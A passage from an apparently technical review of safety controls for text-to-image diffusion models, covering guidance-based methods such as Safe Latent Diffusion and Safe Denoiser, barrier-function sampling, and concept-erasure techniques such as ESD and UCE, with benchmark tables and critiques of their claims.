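For the test, Schramowski and colleagues generated ten pictures per prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4. They counted a picture as inappropriate if either the Q16 or the NudeNet classifier flagged it. Q16 covers many kinds of content, and they used NudeNet to detect exposed genitalia.

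| Category | No control | Negative prompt | Medium | Strong | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 40% | 18% | 20% | 15% | 9% |
| Harassment | 34% | 16% | 17% | 13% | 9% |
| Violence | 43% | 24% | 23% | 17% | 14% |
| Self-harm | 40% | 16% | 16% | 10% | 7% |
| Sexual content | 35% | 12% | 14% | 9% | 6% |
| Shocking images | 52% | 28% | 30% | 20% | 13% |
| Illegal activity | 34% | 14% | 14% | 9% | 6% |
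| Overall | 39% | 18% | 19% | 13% | 9% |

An ordinary negative prompt did about as well as the medium setting, so only the two strongest settings clearly improved on it. Q16 also flags some harmless pictures. Schramowski and colleagues put its false alarm rate at roughly the level in the last column, so many of the pictures still flagged there may be acceptable.

Prompts differ widely from these averages. Without safe guidance, the worst of 25 randomly chosen prompts is expected to give inappropriate pictures 96% of the time. This figure fell only to 72% at the strong setting and 60% at the maximum.

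CLIP scores on ordinary captions hardly changed. In a user study, people judged the guided picture to be at least as good as the unguided one in 62–64% of comparisons. Schramowski and colleagues conclude that users slightly preferred the guided pictures, but these percentages include ties, so they do not establish a preference.

Another experiment tested for ethnic bias with 50 prompts that each combined a nationality with the word "body". Without guidance, over 75% of the pictures for Japan showed nudity, while the average across countries was 35%. The strong setting reduced Japan's share to 12% and the average to about 9%. The ranking of countries still partly matched the original, with a correlation of 0.52.

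Safe guidance can only push images away from content the network has learned to represent. Schramowski and colleagues therefore advise against removing all inappropriate pictures from the training data. But in the nationality test, they got even better results by adding safe guidance to Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was trained on filtered data.

### Why the effect varies between prompts

Yu and Moon (2025) found in *SP-Guard* that the same setting made some prompts safe but left others unsafe, and they trace this to the factor $m$. Because $m$ is capped at 1, a very harmful prompt can't get a stronger push than a mild one. Below the cap, $m$ grows with the gap between the prompt's prediction and the safety prediction, so the push is weakest where the two agree, which is where the picture most resembles the unwanted content.

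The threshold also selects the wrong areas. It only tests whether $d$ is below a small number, so a latent value gets the full push even when the prompt's prediction is far below the safety prediction and the two therefore differ greatly. At stronger settings, the push spreads over unrelated parts of the picture. Yu and Moon show cases where the maximum setting changed a picture almost completely but the result was still unsafe.

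They also measured a larger drop in image quality. Their FID rose by 75%, from 19.36 without safe guidance to 33.85 at the maximum setting, compared with 30% in the original paper.

SP-Guard estimates how risky a prompt is during the first ten sampling steps. It measures the angle between the direction in which the prompt moves the image and the direction of each unsafe concept, then averages the closest match over these steps to get a risk score. The sampler pushes the image away from the unsafe concept in proportion to this score, but applies the push only to the 10% of latent values that the concept affects most.

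On I2P, averaged over four classifiers, the share of unsafe images was 25.2% without a safety control, 10.0% with Safe Latent Diffusion at its maximum setting and 11.2% with SP-Guard. SP-Guard was therefore nearly as safe as the maximum setting, and it damaged ordinary pictures far less, with an FID of only 20.78.

### Steering away from example images

A safety text covers only what its author thought to include, and some unwanted content, such as a particular person's photographs, is easier to specify with pictures. *Training-Free Safe Denoisers for Safe Use of Diffusion Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) derives a method for doing this. The method uses the network's estimate of the clean image, which Tweedie's formula gives from the noise prediction.

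Divide the training images into safe and unsafe ones. Let $D$ be the average clean image that could lie behind the noised image $x_t$, and let $D_{\text{safe}}$ and $D_{\text{unsafe}}$ be the same average over each group. If $p$ is the probability that an unsafe image lies behind $x_t$, then $D = (1-p)\,D_{\text{safe}} + p\,D_{\text{unsafe}}$. Solving for the safe average gives the Safe Denoiser theorem:

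$$D_{\text{safe}} = D + \beta^*\,(D - D_{\text{unsafe}}), \qquad \beta^* = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

For example, suppose an image is a single number, the ordinary prediction is 4, the unsafe prediction is 10 and $p$ is 0.2. The weight is then 0.25 and the safe prediction is $4 + 0.25\,(4-10) = 2.5$. A sampler that used the exact safe prediction at every step would draw only safe images, in their original proportions.

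The weight is the same factor that appears in dynamic negative guidance, and the two rules are equivalent when the base scale is 1. To estimate the unknown quantities, Koulischer and colleagues compare two models' predictions, whereas Kim and colleagues use a set of unsafe example images $y_1,\dots,y_N$ without any training. Their unsafe prediction is an average of these examples, weighted by how likely each is to produce $x_t$ when noised.

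The weight is harder to estimate. Kim and colleagues write it as

$$\beta^*(x_t) = \frac{Z_{\text{unsafe}}\;p_{\text{unsafe},t}(x_t)}{Z_{\text{safe}}\;p_{\text{safe},t}(x_t)}$$

where each $Z$ is the share of safe or unsafe images in the data and each $p$ is the density of that group after noising. The examples give an estimate of the unsafe density. The safe density would require a comparison of $x_t$ with every safe training image at every step, and models such as Stable Diffusion have billions of them. Kim and colleagues therefore use

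$$\beta^*(x_t) \approx \eta\;\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N} q_t(x_t\mid y_n)$$

Here $q_t(x_t\mid y_n)$ is the probability density of reaching $x_t$ by adding noise to example $y_n$, and $\eta$ is a constant that the developer tunes.

This constant approximation removes the guarantee because the true denominator changes with the image and the noise level. In a two-dimensional test, using half the exact weight let some samples into the unsafe region, while using twice the exact weight kept samples out of both the unsafe region and nearby safe areas.

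The practical method departs from the theorem in other ways too. The nudity tests used 515 pictures to represent all possible nudity. The method acts only during roughly the first fifth of the steps, because an average of example pictures disturbs fine detail later. *The Tokens Strike Back* (Yusuf, Shin and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the original Safe Denoiser paper, states that a version for text generation with the same approximate weight offers no theoretical safety guarantee. The image version still helps in practice, and adding it to text-based controls lowered attack success rates.

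### Repulsion within a radius

Kirchhof, Thornton and colleagues (2024), in *Shielded Diffusion*, use a simpler rule, called SPELL. They place a ball of radius $r$, a shield, around each reference image $z_k$. At every step, the sampler checks whether the predicted clean image $\hat x_0$ lies inside a shield. If it does, the sampler moves the prediction straight out to the surface by adding

$$\left(\frac{r}{\lVert \hat x_0 - z_k\rVert} - 1\right)(\hat x_0 - z_k)$$

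If the prediction is at a distance of 6 from a reference whose shield has radius 10, the factor is ⅔ and the prediction moves outwards by 4. The correction is zero outside all shields, so most steps need no change, and Kirchhof and colleagues could use all 1.2 million ImageNet training images as references.

The corrected prediction is certain to lie outside every shield only if the shields do not overlap. Suppose two references lie at 0 and 10 on a line, each with a shield of radius 6. A prediction at 5 is pushed by 1 in each direction, so it stays at 5, inside both shields.

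Kirchhof and colleagues designed the method to prevent copies of training images and to make pictures from the same prompt more varied. To increase variety, the method uses the other pictures in the batch as references. Distance from references suits these tasks better than blocking a concept such as nudity, because a new nude picture can be far from every reference in pixels or latents, and the method would then not change it.

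### Safety-Guided Flow and the case for early guidance

Kim, Kim and Park (2026), in *Safety-Guided Flow*, show that the Safe Denoiser and Shielded Diffusion are closely related. They start from a measure of how far a sample $x$ is from the unsafe examples:

$$E(x) = \text{constant} - \frac2N\sum_{i=1}^{N} k(x,y_i), \qquad k(x,y) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-y\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

This is the squared maximum mean discrepancy, a standard distance between two sets of samples. The kernel $k$ is close to 1 for similar images and close to 0 for distant ones, and the width $\sigma$ sets how quickly it falls. Moving along the gradient of $E$ takes the sample away from the examples:

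$$\nabla E(x) = \frac{2}{\sigma^2}\,Z(x)\left[x - \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i(x)\,y_i\right]$$

Here $Z$ is the average kernel value, and the weights $w_i$ sum to one and are largest for the nearest examples. The bracketed term is the difference between the current prediction and a weighted average of unsafe images, so it points in the same direction as the practical Safe Denoiser's push when both use the same kernel.

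The link to Shielded Diffusion is looser. Both methods push directly away from a single reference, but with different strengths. With a width of 1, the gradient's strength is 0.2 at a distance of 0.1, peaks at 1.2 at a distance of 1 and falls to 0.07 at a distance of 3. A shield of radius 2 pushes with strength 1.9 at a distance of 0.1 and has no effect beyond a distance of 2. Kim, Kim and Park show that a suitable width makes the two strengths equal at one chosen distance if the guidance is strong enough, and they add a cut-off at the shield's radius.

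They also use control theory to argue for early guidance. Let $h(x)$ be a function that is positive for safe images and negative for unsafe ones. Time $s$ runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the finished image, and $\beta(s)$ is the strength of guidance. Their theorem makes two assumptions about samples near the boundary, where $h$ is close to 0:

- The guidance always increases $h$, at a rate of at least $\mu$ per unit of strength.
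- The model's own movement changes $h$ at a rate of at most $L\,|h|$.

For a constant $L$, the theorem's lower bound on the safety margin at time $s_c$ is

$$h(x_{s_c}) \ge e^{L s_c}\,h(x_0) + \mu\int_0^{s_c} e^{L(s_c-u)}\,\beta(u)\,du$$

The exponential inside the integral gives early guidance more weight because an early push also prevents later drift. The deeper a sample is on the unsafe side, the faster it can drift even deeper. With $L=2$ and a deadline of 0.4, guidance at the start counts 2.2 times as much as guidance at the deadline.

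Kim, Kim and Park list the first assumption as a limitation and call the second strong. The proof also has a gap, because the second assumption limits how far the model moves but not in which direction, and the lower bound follows from it only on the unsafe side. With $L=1$, a deadline of 1, a starting margin of 0.04 and no guidance, the bound gives a margin of at least $0.04\,e \approx 0.11$, but the assumption allows the model to drift back until the margin is only $0.04/e \approx 0.015$. In this worst case on the safe side, late guidance has more weight than early guidance, so the theorem does not establish that early guidance is better in general.

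The experiments are better evidence. Kim, Kim and Park added their guidance to SAFREE, which filters the prompt, and varied when the guidance acted. Hostile prompts succeeded least often when it covered only the first 20% or 40% of sampling. Results worsened when they moved this window later or lengthened it, even with the same total guidance. Results also worsened when they lengthened the window and kept the same strength per step, which increased the total. The theorem cannot explain this last result, because extra guidance only raises its bound.

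Early stopping also protected picture quality. In one test, Kim, Kim and Park used a version of Stable Diffusion 2.1 that had memorised a small training set, treating the training images as the unsafe examples. The table shows the 95th percentile of similarity to training images, meaning that 5% of generated pictures scored higher.

| Guidance | Similarity to training images | FID |
|---|---|---|
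| None | 0.437 | 41.19 |
| Throughout | 0.317 | 43.07 |
| Early steps only | 0.328 | 32.44 |

Stopping the guidance early kept most of the reduction in copying and produced much better pictures. In another test, on Stable Diffusion 3, early guidance made pictures slightly more varied than the plain model and raised FID from 29.77 to 31.81. At the same nominal strength, Shielded Diffusion made pictures much more varied but had an FID of 48.50. At a lower strength, the two methods performed almost identically. With 515 examples, Safety-Guided Flow added 0.04 seconds to the 3.18 seconds that Stable Diffusion 1.4 needed per picture.

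### Filtering the prompt and choosing a correction

SAFREE (Yoon et al., 2024) changes the prompt's vectors before they reach the image network. It finds words whose vectors lie close to a set of unsafe directions and removes the unsafe part of those vectors by projection. For a vector $e$ and one unsafe direction $u$ of length 1, projection gives $e - (e\cdot u)\,u$, which turns $(3,4)$ into $(0,4)$ when $u = (1,0)$. SAFREE also adjusts the influence of the filtered text during sampling, but it does not redo its analysis of the prompt.

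*Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) runs on top of either SAFREE or Safe Latent Diffusion and decides at every step whether to add a correction. The candidates are a direct correction and a milder one that protects the harmless part of the prompt. For each, it calculates how well the correction matches the evidence of unsafe content, how compatible it is with the rest of the prompt, and how much it would also suppress harmless content. It rejects corrections that would do too much damage and picks the remaining one that best matches the evidence of unsafe content. If neither qualifies, it uses only the original control.

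On CoPro, a set of prompts in the same seven categories as I2P, this addition lowered the average probability of inappropriate content from 15.3% to 8.8% with SAFREE and from 17.0% to 13.1% with Safe Latent Diffusion. CLIP scores fell by about half a point in both cases.

All these methods mainly push the image away from unsafe content without specifying what should replace it. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Kil, Nam and colleagues, 2026) pairs each kind of unsafe content with a safe alternative, such as "naked body" with "clothed person". The method uses example pictures and words to find the affected area, then adds the difference between the safe and unsafe directions only there.

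### Sampling with a formal guarantee

Control engineers use barrier functions to keep a robot or vehicle out of forbidden states. A barrier function $h$ is at least 0 in every allowed state and negative elsewhere. *SafeDiffuser* (2023) applied them to diffusion models that plan a robot's path, where a formula can describe the obstacles. But a path forced to be safe too early could get stuck behind an obstacle.

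*Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions* (Gadginmath, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti, 2026) tightens the constraint gradually during sampling, because pure noise almost always violates the full constraint, $h(x_t) \ge 0$. The method adds an allowance $e_t$ that starts large enough to cover the initial violation and shrinks to zero by the end. The sampler keeps $h(x_t)+e_t$ at or above zero throughout. If the noise starts at $h=-4$ and the allowance shrinks evenly from 4, $h$ must be at least −2 halfway through and at least 0 at the end.

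Write $\tilde h_t = h(x_t) + e_t$. At each step of length $\Delta t$, the sampler must satisfy

$$\tilde h_{\text{next}} \ge (1-\alpha\,\Delta t)\,\tilde h_{\text{now}}, \qquad 0 < \alpha\,\Delta t \le 1$$

A value that starts at or above zero can then never become negative, and the allowance is zero at the end, so $h(x_0)\ge0$. The program draws the fresh noise first and then calculates the smallest push that meets the condition, so the guarantee holds for every draw of noise, not only on average. If the model's own step already meets the condition, the push is zero.

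Gadginmath and colleagues also favour early intervention. They derive a bound on how much a push changes the distribution. The bound grows with the squared size of the push divided by the variance of the fresh noise, so the same push has a smaller bound when there is more noise. Their proof assumes the push is independent of that noise, but the program draws the noise first and then chooses the push. This makes the formula a useful guide rather than an established bound.

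The guarantee has a gap in practice because, for most functions $h$, the program can't solve the condition exactly and uses a straight-line approximation instead. The error shrinks as the steps get smaller, but Gadginmath and colleagues do not bound the total error over a run. They observed no violations in their finished samples.

Gadginmath and colleagues ran their image tests on a model that generates bedrooms directly in pixels. One test required a patch of 50 by 70 pixels to match a picture of a window, and another required dark or brown colours in the bottom third. The model built plausible rooms around these constraints, whereas an earlier method that forced the constraint at every step left what looked like a strip of black tape. Variety in the rest of the picture fell by about 10%. For latent models, they claim that the guarantee holds only to within the decoder's reconstruction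 error.

### Writing "unsafe image" as a constraint

These tests constrain colours, which are easy to write a formula for. A safety guarantee needs a differentiable function that is negative for every unsafe image and at least zero for every safe one. Copying is the harm that comes closest to having such a function, because $h$ could be the distance to the nearest protected picture minus a radius. But the guarantee would cover only the listed pictures, and only copies that are close by that measure.

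For nudity or violence, the obvious choice is a classifier, with $h$ equal to the highest acceptable score minus the image's score. The guarantee would then cover only the classifier's score, not the image's actual content. Q16 flags harmless pictures, and Kil and colleagues found that Q16 and NudeNet often rate meaningless noise as safe, so a sampler could satisfy the constraint by ruining the picture. The sampler would also follow the classifier's gradient, which Ho and Salimans compared to an adversarial attack, so it might produce images that fool the classifier.

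Using the smallest possible push makes this worse. In a physics test by Gadginmath and colleagues, the finished sample lay almost exactly on the boundary because the method used all the allowed tolerance. If the constraint were a nudity classifier, corrected images could likewise end up just below the highest acceptable score, where the classifier's mistakes matter most.

People also disagree about where the boundary should be. Schramowski and colleagues offer several settings because a professional artist and a four-year-old need different limits. A provider can choose a threshold for each audience, but no proof about the sampler can show that the threshold is right.

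If a provider trusts a classifier, it can get the same guarantee without barrier functions by discarding every image that fails and generating another. Kirchhof and colleagues reject this approach for their task because repeated sampling takes too much computation. A barrier function would avoid the extra attempts, but its images would still be only as safe as the classifier is accurate.

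## Concept erasure: training a model to imitate its own negative guidance

Concept erasure builds the effect of safe guidance into a model's weights, so there is no separate code for a downloader to delete. Gandikota and colleagues developed the best-known method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), in 2023. It trains a model to output the negatively guided prediction by itself when a prompt names the unwanted concept. Unlike most rival methods, ESD derives its training target directly from score arithmetic.

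### The training target

ESD starts from the same division that underlies negative prompts. Let $p$ be the original model's distribution and $c$ the concept to erase. The edited model should sample from

$$p_{\text{new}}(x) \propto \frac{p(x)}{p(c\mid x)^{\eta}}$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength of the erasure. By the same steps as for classifier-free guidance, the target in terms of noise predictions is

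$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \epsilon^*(x_t,t) - \eta\,\bigl[\epsilon^*(x_t,t,c) - \epsilon^*(x_t,t)\bigr]$$

The asterisk marks a frozen copy of the original model. Training reduces the squared difference between this target and the edited model's prediction for the concept's name, $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)$. If the frozen model predicts 0.2 for one latent value without a prompt and 0.5 with the prompt "nudity", the edited model learns to predict −0.1 for "nudity" at $\eta=1$ and −0.7 at $\eta=3$.

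Classifier-free guidance then magnifies the effect during sampling. At a guidance scale of 7.5, the original model's guided prediction is $0.2+7.5\times0.3=2.45$. If training has left the unconditional prediction at 0.2, the edited model's guided prediction at $\eta=1$ is $0.2-7.5\times0.3=-2.05$, so prompting with the concept's name now steers the image away from the concept, as a strong negative prompt would.

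*All but One* (2023), a paper on a competing method, reports that ESD tends to replace an erased concept with something completely unrelated. This may be because division favours images unlike the concept, as the earlier example of the woman and the white house showed. ESD also inherits the other flaws of division.

The formula for $p_{\text{new}}$ describes a change to everything the model generates, but the training loss covers only the prediction for the concept's name. The loss has no term that protects other prompts, so the effect on them depends on which weights the training changes.

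### Why the method needs no images

Ordinary diffusion training needs clean pictures because the model learns to predict the noise added to them. ESD doesn't need clean pictures because it computes the training target from two predictions that the frozen model can make for any unfinished image.

The edited model supplies the unfinished images too. In each update, it starts from noise and partly denoises an image for the prompt $c$. The frozen model then predicts the noise in that image twice, once with the prompt and once without. The program combines the two predictions into a target and adjusts the edited model's weights to match it. To erase nudity, a developer therefore needs only the word, not a collection of explicit pictures. But training can only push the model away from what it already associates with that word.

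Gandikota and colleagues did use a picture in one variant, which erases a single artwork. They added noise to Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* and trained the model on the result. The edited model no longer reproduced the painting but still imitated Van Gogh's style. Erasing several artworks at once damaged other artworks that the model had memorised.

### Which layers to train

Gandikota and colleagues tested two versions of ESD that train different layers. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, which bring the prompt into the image network, so the edit takes effect mainly when the prompt's text vectors resemble those of the erased name. ESD-u changes all the other layers of the image network. As the car pictures showed, these layers contribute features of a concept even when the prompt doesn't name it.

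When the researchers erased "Van Gogh" with ESD-u, other artists' styles also lost some of their features. ESD-x left those styles nearly unchanged, so the researchers recommend it for erasing an artist's style. They recommend ESD-u for erasing nudity, because many I2P prompts lead to nude pictures without mentioning nudity. In I2P's sexual category, erasing "nudity" at $\eta=3$ lowered the share of inappropriate pictures from 35% to 23% with ESD-x and to 12% with ESD-u.

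ESD-x also affects phrases that weren't used in training. Gandikota and colleagues erased descriptions such as "A famous landmark of Paris" and then asked for the Eiffel Tower by name. The tower appeared in 79 of 100 pictures from the original model and in an average of 38 of 100 from the edited models. The text encoder gives related phrases similar vectors, so erasing one phrase partly erases the others.

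### Nudity and the comparison with filtered training data

For the main nudity test, Gandikota and colleagues applied ESD-u at $\eta=1$ to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and generated one picture for each I2P prompt. The number of pictures in which NudeNet found exposed body parts fell from 796 to 134, a drop of 83%. Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was trained on filtered data, produced 417 such pictures.

A thousand small training updates produced a lower count than retraining on filtered data. But version 2.0 also has a different text encoder, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of filtering. The counts also do not show whether the concept is gone from the weights or only absent from pictures made with these prompts.

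ESD did less well against Safe Latent Diffusion on a broader test that combined NudeNet with the Q16 classifier. In the sexual category, 16% of pictures from ESD-u at $\eta=1$ were inappropriate, compared with 14% for Safe Latent Diffusion at its medium setting and 6% at its maximum. Erasing "nudity" had little effect in the violence category, where the share of inappropriate pictures fell from 43% to 37%. Training a model to erase Safe Latent Diffusion's whole list of unsafe content lowered that share to 24%.

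A larger $\eta$ removes more nudity but also damages other content. This damage was measured by generating 1,000 pictures of each of ten ordinary objects and checking whether a classifier still recognised them. The original model's FID on ordinary captions was 14.50.

| Strength $\eta$ | Reduction in nudity | Loss of accuracy on objects | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% | 13.68 |
| 3 | 88% | 14% | 17.27 |
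| 10 | 92% | 34% | not reported |

Raising $\eta$ from 1 to 10 removes about half of the remaining nudity but does nearly five times the damage. FID improves slightly at $\eta=1$, possibly because a model that draws less nudity produces images closer to the reference photographs, which contain none.

### Artistic styles and object classes

The style study used the five modern artists and art series mentioned earlier. Thirteen participants each gave about 170 ratings. For each rating, they saw five real works by an artist and one other picture, and rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the same artist had made it. This picture could be another real work by the artist, a work by a similar artist, or a generated imitation.

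| Picture | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Real work by the artist | 3.85 |
| Original model's imitation | 3.21 |
| Real work by a similar artist | 3.16 |
| Imitation after a negative prompt | 2.22 |
| Imitation after Safe Latent Diffusion | 2.00 |
| Imitation after ESD-x | 1.12 |

The participants found the original model's imitations about as convincing as real works by a similar artist. ESD-x removed the resemblance almost completely. It also did the least harm to other artists' styles. Imitations of those artists still scored 2.92 with ESD-x, compared with 2.50 for Safe Latent Diffusion and 2.44 for the negative prompt. Thirteen people is a small sample, but the gap between ESD-x and the other two methods is several times the margin of error.

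Classes of objects were harder to erase. Gandikota and colleagues trained ten ESD-u models, each with one class erased, and generated 500 pictures per class with every model. A standard classifier recognised the erased class in 12.6% of pictures on average, down from 78.2% before erasure. Its accuracy on the other nine classes also fell, from 78.2% to 63.2%.

The results behind these averages varied widely by class. Erasing "French horn" cut its recognition from 99.6% to 0.4%, but accuracy on the other classes also fell, from 75.8% to 49.4%. Erasing "church" largely failed, and the classifier still recognised a church in 54.2% of the pictures. The edited model often left out the crosses but kept the building.

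### The claim about access to the weights

Gandikota and colleagues claim in their preprint's abstract that their erasure "cannot be circumvented", even by someone with the weights. The abstract published at the ICCV computer vision conference in October 2023 repeats the claim word for word. But the preprint's introduction says only that users cannot "easily" circumvent the erasure, and the project website calls it "not easy to circumvent".

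The reported experiments did not include a test in which someone with access to the weights tried to restore an erased concept. The evidence therefore supports the claim that erasure is harder to disable than a filter, but it does not show that erasure is impossible to undo.

### Mapping a concept to a substitute

ESD specifies what the model should move away from but not what it should draw instead. *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kumari, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), published at the same conference, describes a method in which the developer chooses a substitute, called an anchor. For example, "Grumpy Cat" becomes "cat", and "Van Gogh painting" becomes "painting".

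Their aim is to make the model's distribution for the erased concept $c$ match the original distribution for the anchor $a$. They measure the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. For a diffusion model this leads to the loss

$$\bigl\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c) - \text{sg}\,[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,a)]\bigr\rVert^2$$

averaged over noise levels with suitable weights. The symbol sg means that the training treats the anchor's prediction as fixed, so only the prediction for the erased concept moves. Suppose the predictions are 0.2 without a prompt, 0.4 for "cat" and 0.5 for "Grumpy Cat". This method trains the model to answer "Grumpy Cat" with 0.4, whereas ESD at $\eta=1$ would train it to answer with −0.1.

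A second version pairs prompts for Grumpy Cat with pictures of random cats and trains on them with the ordinary diffusion loss. It learned more slowly and did more harm to similar concepts. Both versions need pictures, which the model can generate. Kumari and colleagues made 1,000 for each concept from 200 prompts, and an edit took about five minutes. They also kept training on ordinary cat pictures, because "Grumpy Cat" contains the word "cat" and the edit could otherwise damage the model's pictures of all cats.

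This family copies the model's prediction for one prompt to another, without any score arithmetic. The two approaches give the same target when ESD's $\eta$ is 0 and the anchor is the empty prompt, because both then use the unconditional prediction. *All but One* reports that substitution also affects concepts near the anchor.

### Closed-form edits of attention weights

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, replaced training with a formula. Their method, UCE, edits the matrices that turn text vectors into keys and values in the cross-attention layers. Let $W^{\text{old}}$ be one of these matrices, $c_i$ the text vector of a concept to erase, $c_i^*$ the vector of its substitute and $c_j$ the vector of a concept to preserve. The new matrix $W$ minimises

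$$\sum_{i}\lVert Wc_i - W^{\text{old}}c_i^*\rVert^2 + \sum_{j}\lVert Wc_j - W^{\text{old}}c_j\rVert^2$$

The first sum gives each erased concept the output of its substitute, and the second keeps the preserved concepts as they were. This is a least-squares problem with an exact solution:

$$W = \Bigl(\sum_i W^{\text{old}}c_i^*c_i^{\top} + \sum_j W^{\text{old}}c_jc_j^{\top}\Bigr)\Bigl(\sum_i c_ic_i^{\top} + \sum_j c_jc_j^{\top}\Bigr)^{-1}$$

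The substitute for an artist can be "art", and for nudity it is the empty prompt. The calculation takes less than a minute and can handle many concepts at once.

A small example shows how such an edit can harm concepts on neither list. Suppose the text vectors have two numbers and the old matrix adds them. The erased concept is $(1,0)$, its new output should be 0, and the preserved concept is $(0,1)$. The solution is a matrix that ignores the first number. The output for a related concept at $(0.8,0.6)$ then falls from 1.4 to 0.6, because it shares most of its vector with the erased concept.

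On the same ten object classes, UCE lowered recognition of the erased class to 2.6% and left accuracy on the other classes at 79.8%, both clearly better than ESD-u. It was weaker against nudity, which it reduced by 49% on I2P, compared with 64% for ESD-u. This fits the difference in the layers they change, since UCE changes only cross-attention. The 64% is also well below the 83% implied by the counts in the original ESD paper, even though both tests used I2P and NudeNet, so such figures evidently depend on details of the test.

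UCE also degrades the model's images when it erases too many concepts. In the UCE paper, Gandikota and colleagues took a list of 1,000 artists, erased some and preserved the rest. Erasing 100 artists raised FID only slightly, from 14.49 to 15.09, but erasing 500 raised it to 72.40. The CLIP score fell from 31.32 to 21.06, so the pictures no longer matched their prompts well.

RECE (Gong et al., 2024) starts from UCE's edit and repeats it for text vectors that would still produce the concept. *Empty SPACE* (2026) builds on UCE's objective to compute a sparse matrix, in which many entries are zero. These methods use text vectors and attention weights but no noise predictions, so they don't rely on score arithmetic.

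### Gradient ascent and task vectors

Ordinary training lowers the diffusion loss on a set of pictures. Gradient ascent raises it on pictures of the unwanted concept, so that the model becomes worse at denoising them. Kumari and colleagues tried a version of this as a baseline. It minimises

$$\max(1-L,\,0) + \lambda\,\lVert\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2$$

where $L$ is the diffusion loss on the concept's pictures, $\theta$ stands for the edited weights and $\theta^*$ for the original ones. The first term stops pushing once the loss reaches 1, and the second keeps the weights close to where they started.

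The baseline's pictures became noisy as training continued. It also damaged concepts similar to the erased one, such as the robot BB8 when the researchers erased R2D2. Its loss only requires the prediction to be far from the true noise. Many predictions meet that requirement, but few of them lead to a normal picture. ESD's subtraction instead specifies one prediction for every unfinished image.

Task vectors, which Ilharco and colleagues proposed in 2022 for neural networks in general, use subtraction too. A developer trains a copy of the model further on the unwanted concept, which gives weights $\theta_c$, and then subtracts the change:

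$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta^* - \lambda\,(\theta_c - \theta^*)$$

This resembles negative guidance only in form, with weights in place of scores. A network's output is not a linear function of its weights, so subtracting weights does not subtract the corresponding scores. This approach lacks the link to a ratio of probabilities that at least approximately justifies ESD's target.

### Erasure in newer models

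*Beyond Text Prompts* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) still uses ESD's training target, the negatively guided prediction. It replaces the concept's single name with mixtures of many related phrases and adds reference pictures of it.

*Obliviate* (2026) applies the idea to autoregressive image models, which generate a picture piece by piece instead of removing noise. These models have no score, but they can also make predictions with and without a concept, and a developer can subtract one prediction from the other. Stronger negative guidance generally erased more, but it also sharply raised FID on one of the three models, EMU3-Gen.

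Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026) argue in *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* that methods based on training require too much computation for the largest models. Their method, BLOCK, replaces a narrow layer between the text encoder and the image network with a transcoder, a small network that imitates the layer but splits its computation into separate features. BLOCK then rewrites the features that respond to the concept's words so that these words produce the same output as an empty text. This again maps a concept to a substitute, but without adding or subtracting scores. Training the transcoder took between 10 and 100 minutes, and each erasure took about a second.

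On I2P prompts, the original FLUX model produced 605 detections of nudity. BLOCK lowered the count to 153, UCE to 173 and EraseAnything to 199. But EraseAnything, a training-based method, increased FID the least, from 21.32 to 21.75, so training a model of this size is feasible, even if it requires more resources than the alternatives.

### Damage to related concepts

The usual quality checks can miss much of the damage that erasure does, because they use captions of everyday scenes, most of which have little to do with the erased concept. Li and colleagues therefore measured how well a model could still generate things that resemble the erased concept or appear in similar settings. For "gun" they tested phones, cameras and umbrellas, and for "tench", a freshwater fish, they tested dolphins, whales and goldfish. The table shows results for four of these six concepts.

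| Model | Phone, after erasing "gun" | Camera, after erasing "gun" | Whale, after erasing "tench" | Goldfish, after erasing "tench" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 98% | 93% | 98% | 98% |
| ESD | 80% | 68% | 76% | 76% |
| UCE | 94% | 87% | 76% | 60% |
| Li and colleagues | 96% | 92% | 95% | 96% |

ESD damaged cameras far more than UCE did, but UCE damaged goldfish more. The method of Li and colleagues trains on ESD's target yet preserved nearly everything, so subtracting predictions need not cause this much damage. Their method also uses reference pictures, but these alone did not prevent the damage: Co-Erasing, an earlier method that uses them too, left cameras at 40%. Li and colleagues designed both the measure and the best-performing method, so an independent test would be more convincing.

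Erasing a concept does more damage to closely related concepts. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues, 2026) erased dog breeds from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and used a classifier to check which breeds the model could still draw. It scored the unedited model at 100%. The only breed in the table is the Chesapeake Bay retriever.

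| Method | One breed erased: that breed | One breed erased: other breeds | Ten breeds erased: those breeds | Ten breeds erased: other breeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-x | 24% | 50% | 25% | 36% |
| ESD-u | 32% | 42% | 19% | 27% |
| UCE | 4% | 49% | 4% | 10% |
| RECE | 0% | 61% | 2% | 20% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 0% | 57% | 70% | 64% |

After one breed was erased, the model lost roughly 40% to 60% of its accuracy on the others. After UCE erased ten breeds, the model could hardly draw any breed correctly. Safe Latent Diffusion leaves the weights unchanged but still did considerable damage with one breed, so editing weights is not the only cause. With ten breeds, it did less damage but mostly failed to suppress them.

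Shi and colleagues also asked for pictures of two celebrities together after erasing one of them. With Bill Clinton erased, the other person remained recognisable in 15% of the pictures from ESD-u, 59% from UCE and 95% from Safe Latent Diffusion. ESD-u probably did poorly because it changes layers that process every face. Their own method kept the second person recognisable in 97%, and after erasing ten breeds it retained 92% accuracy on the others. But it works during sampling and switches on separate corrections for the concepts it finds in a prompt, so it can't replace a weight edit when the provider publishes the model.

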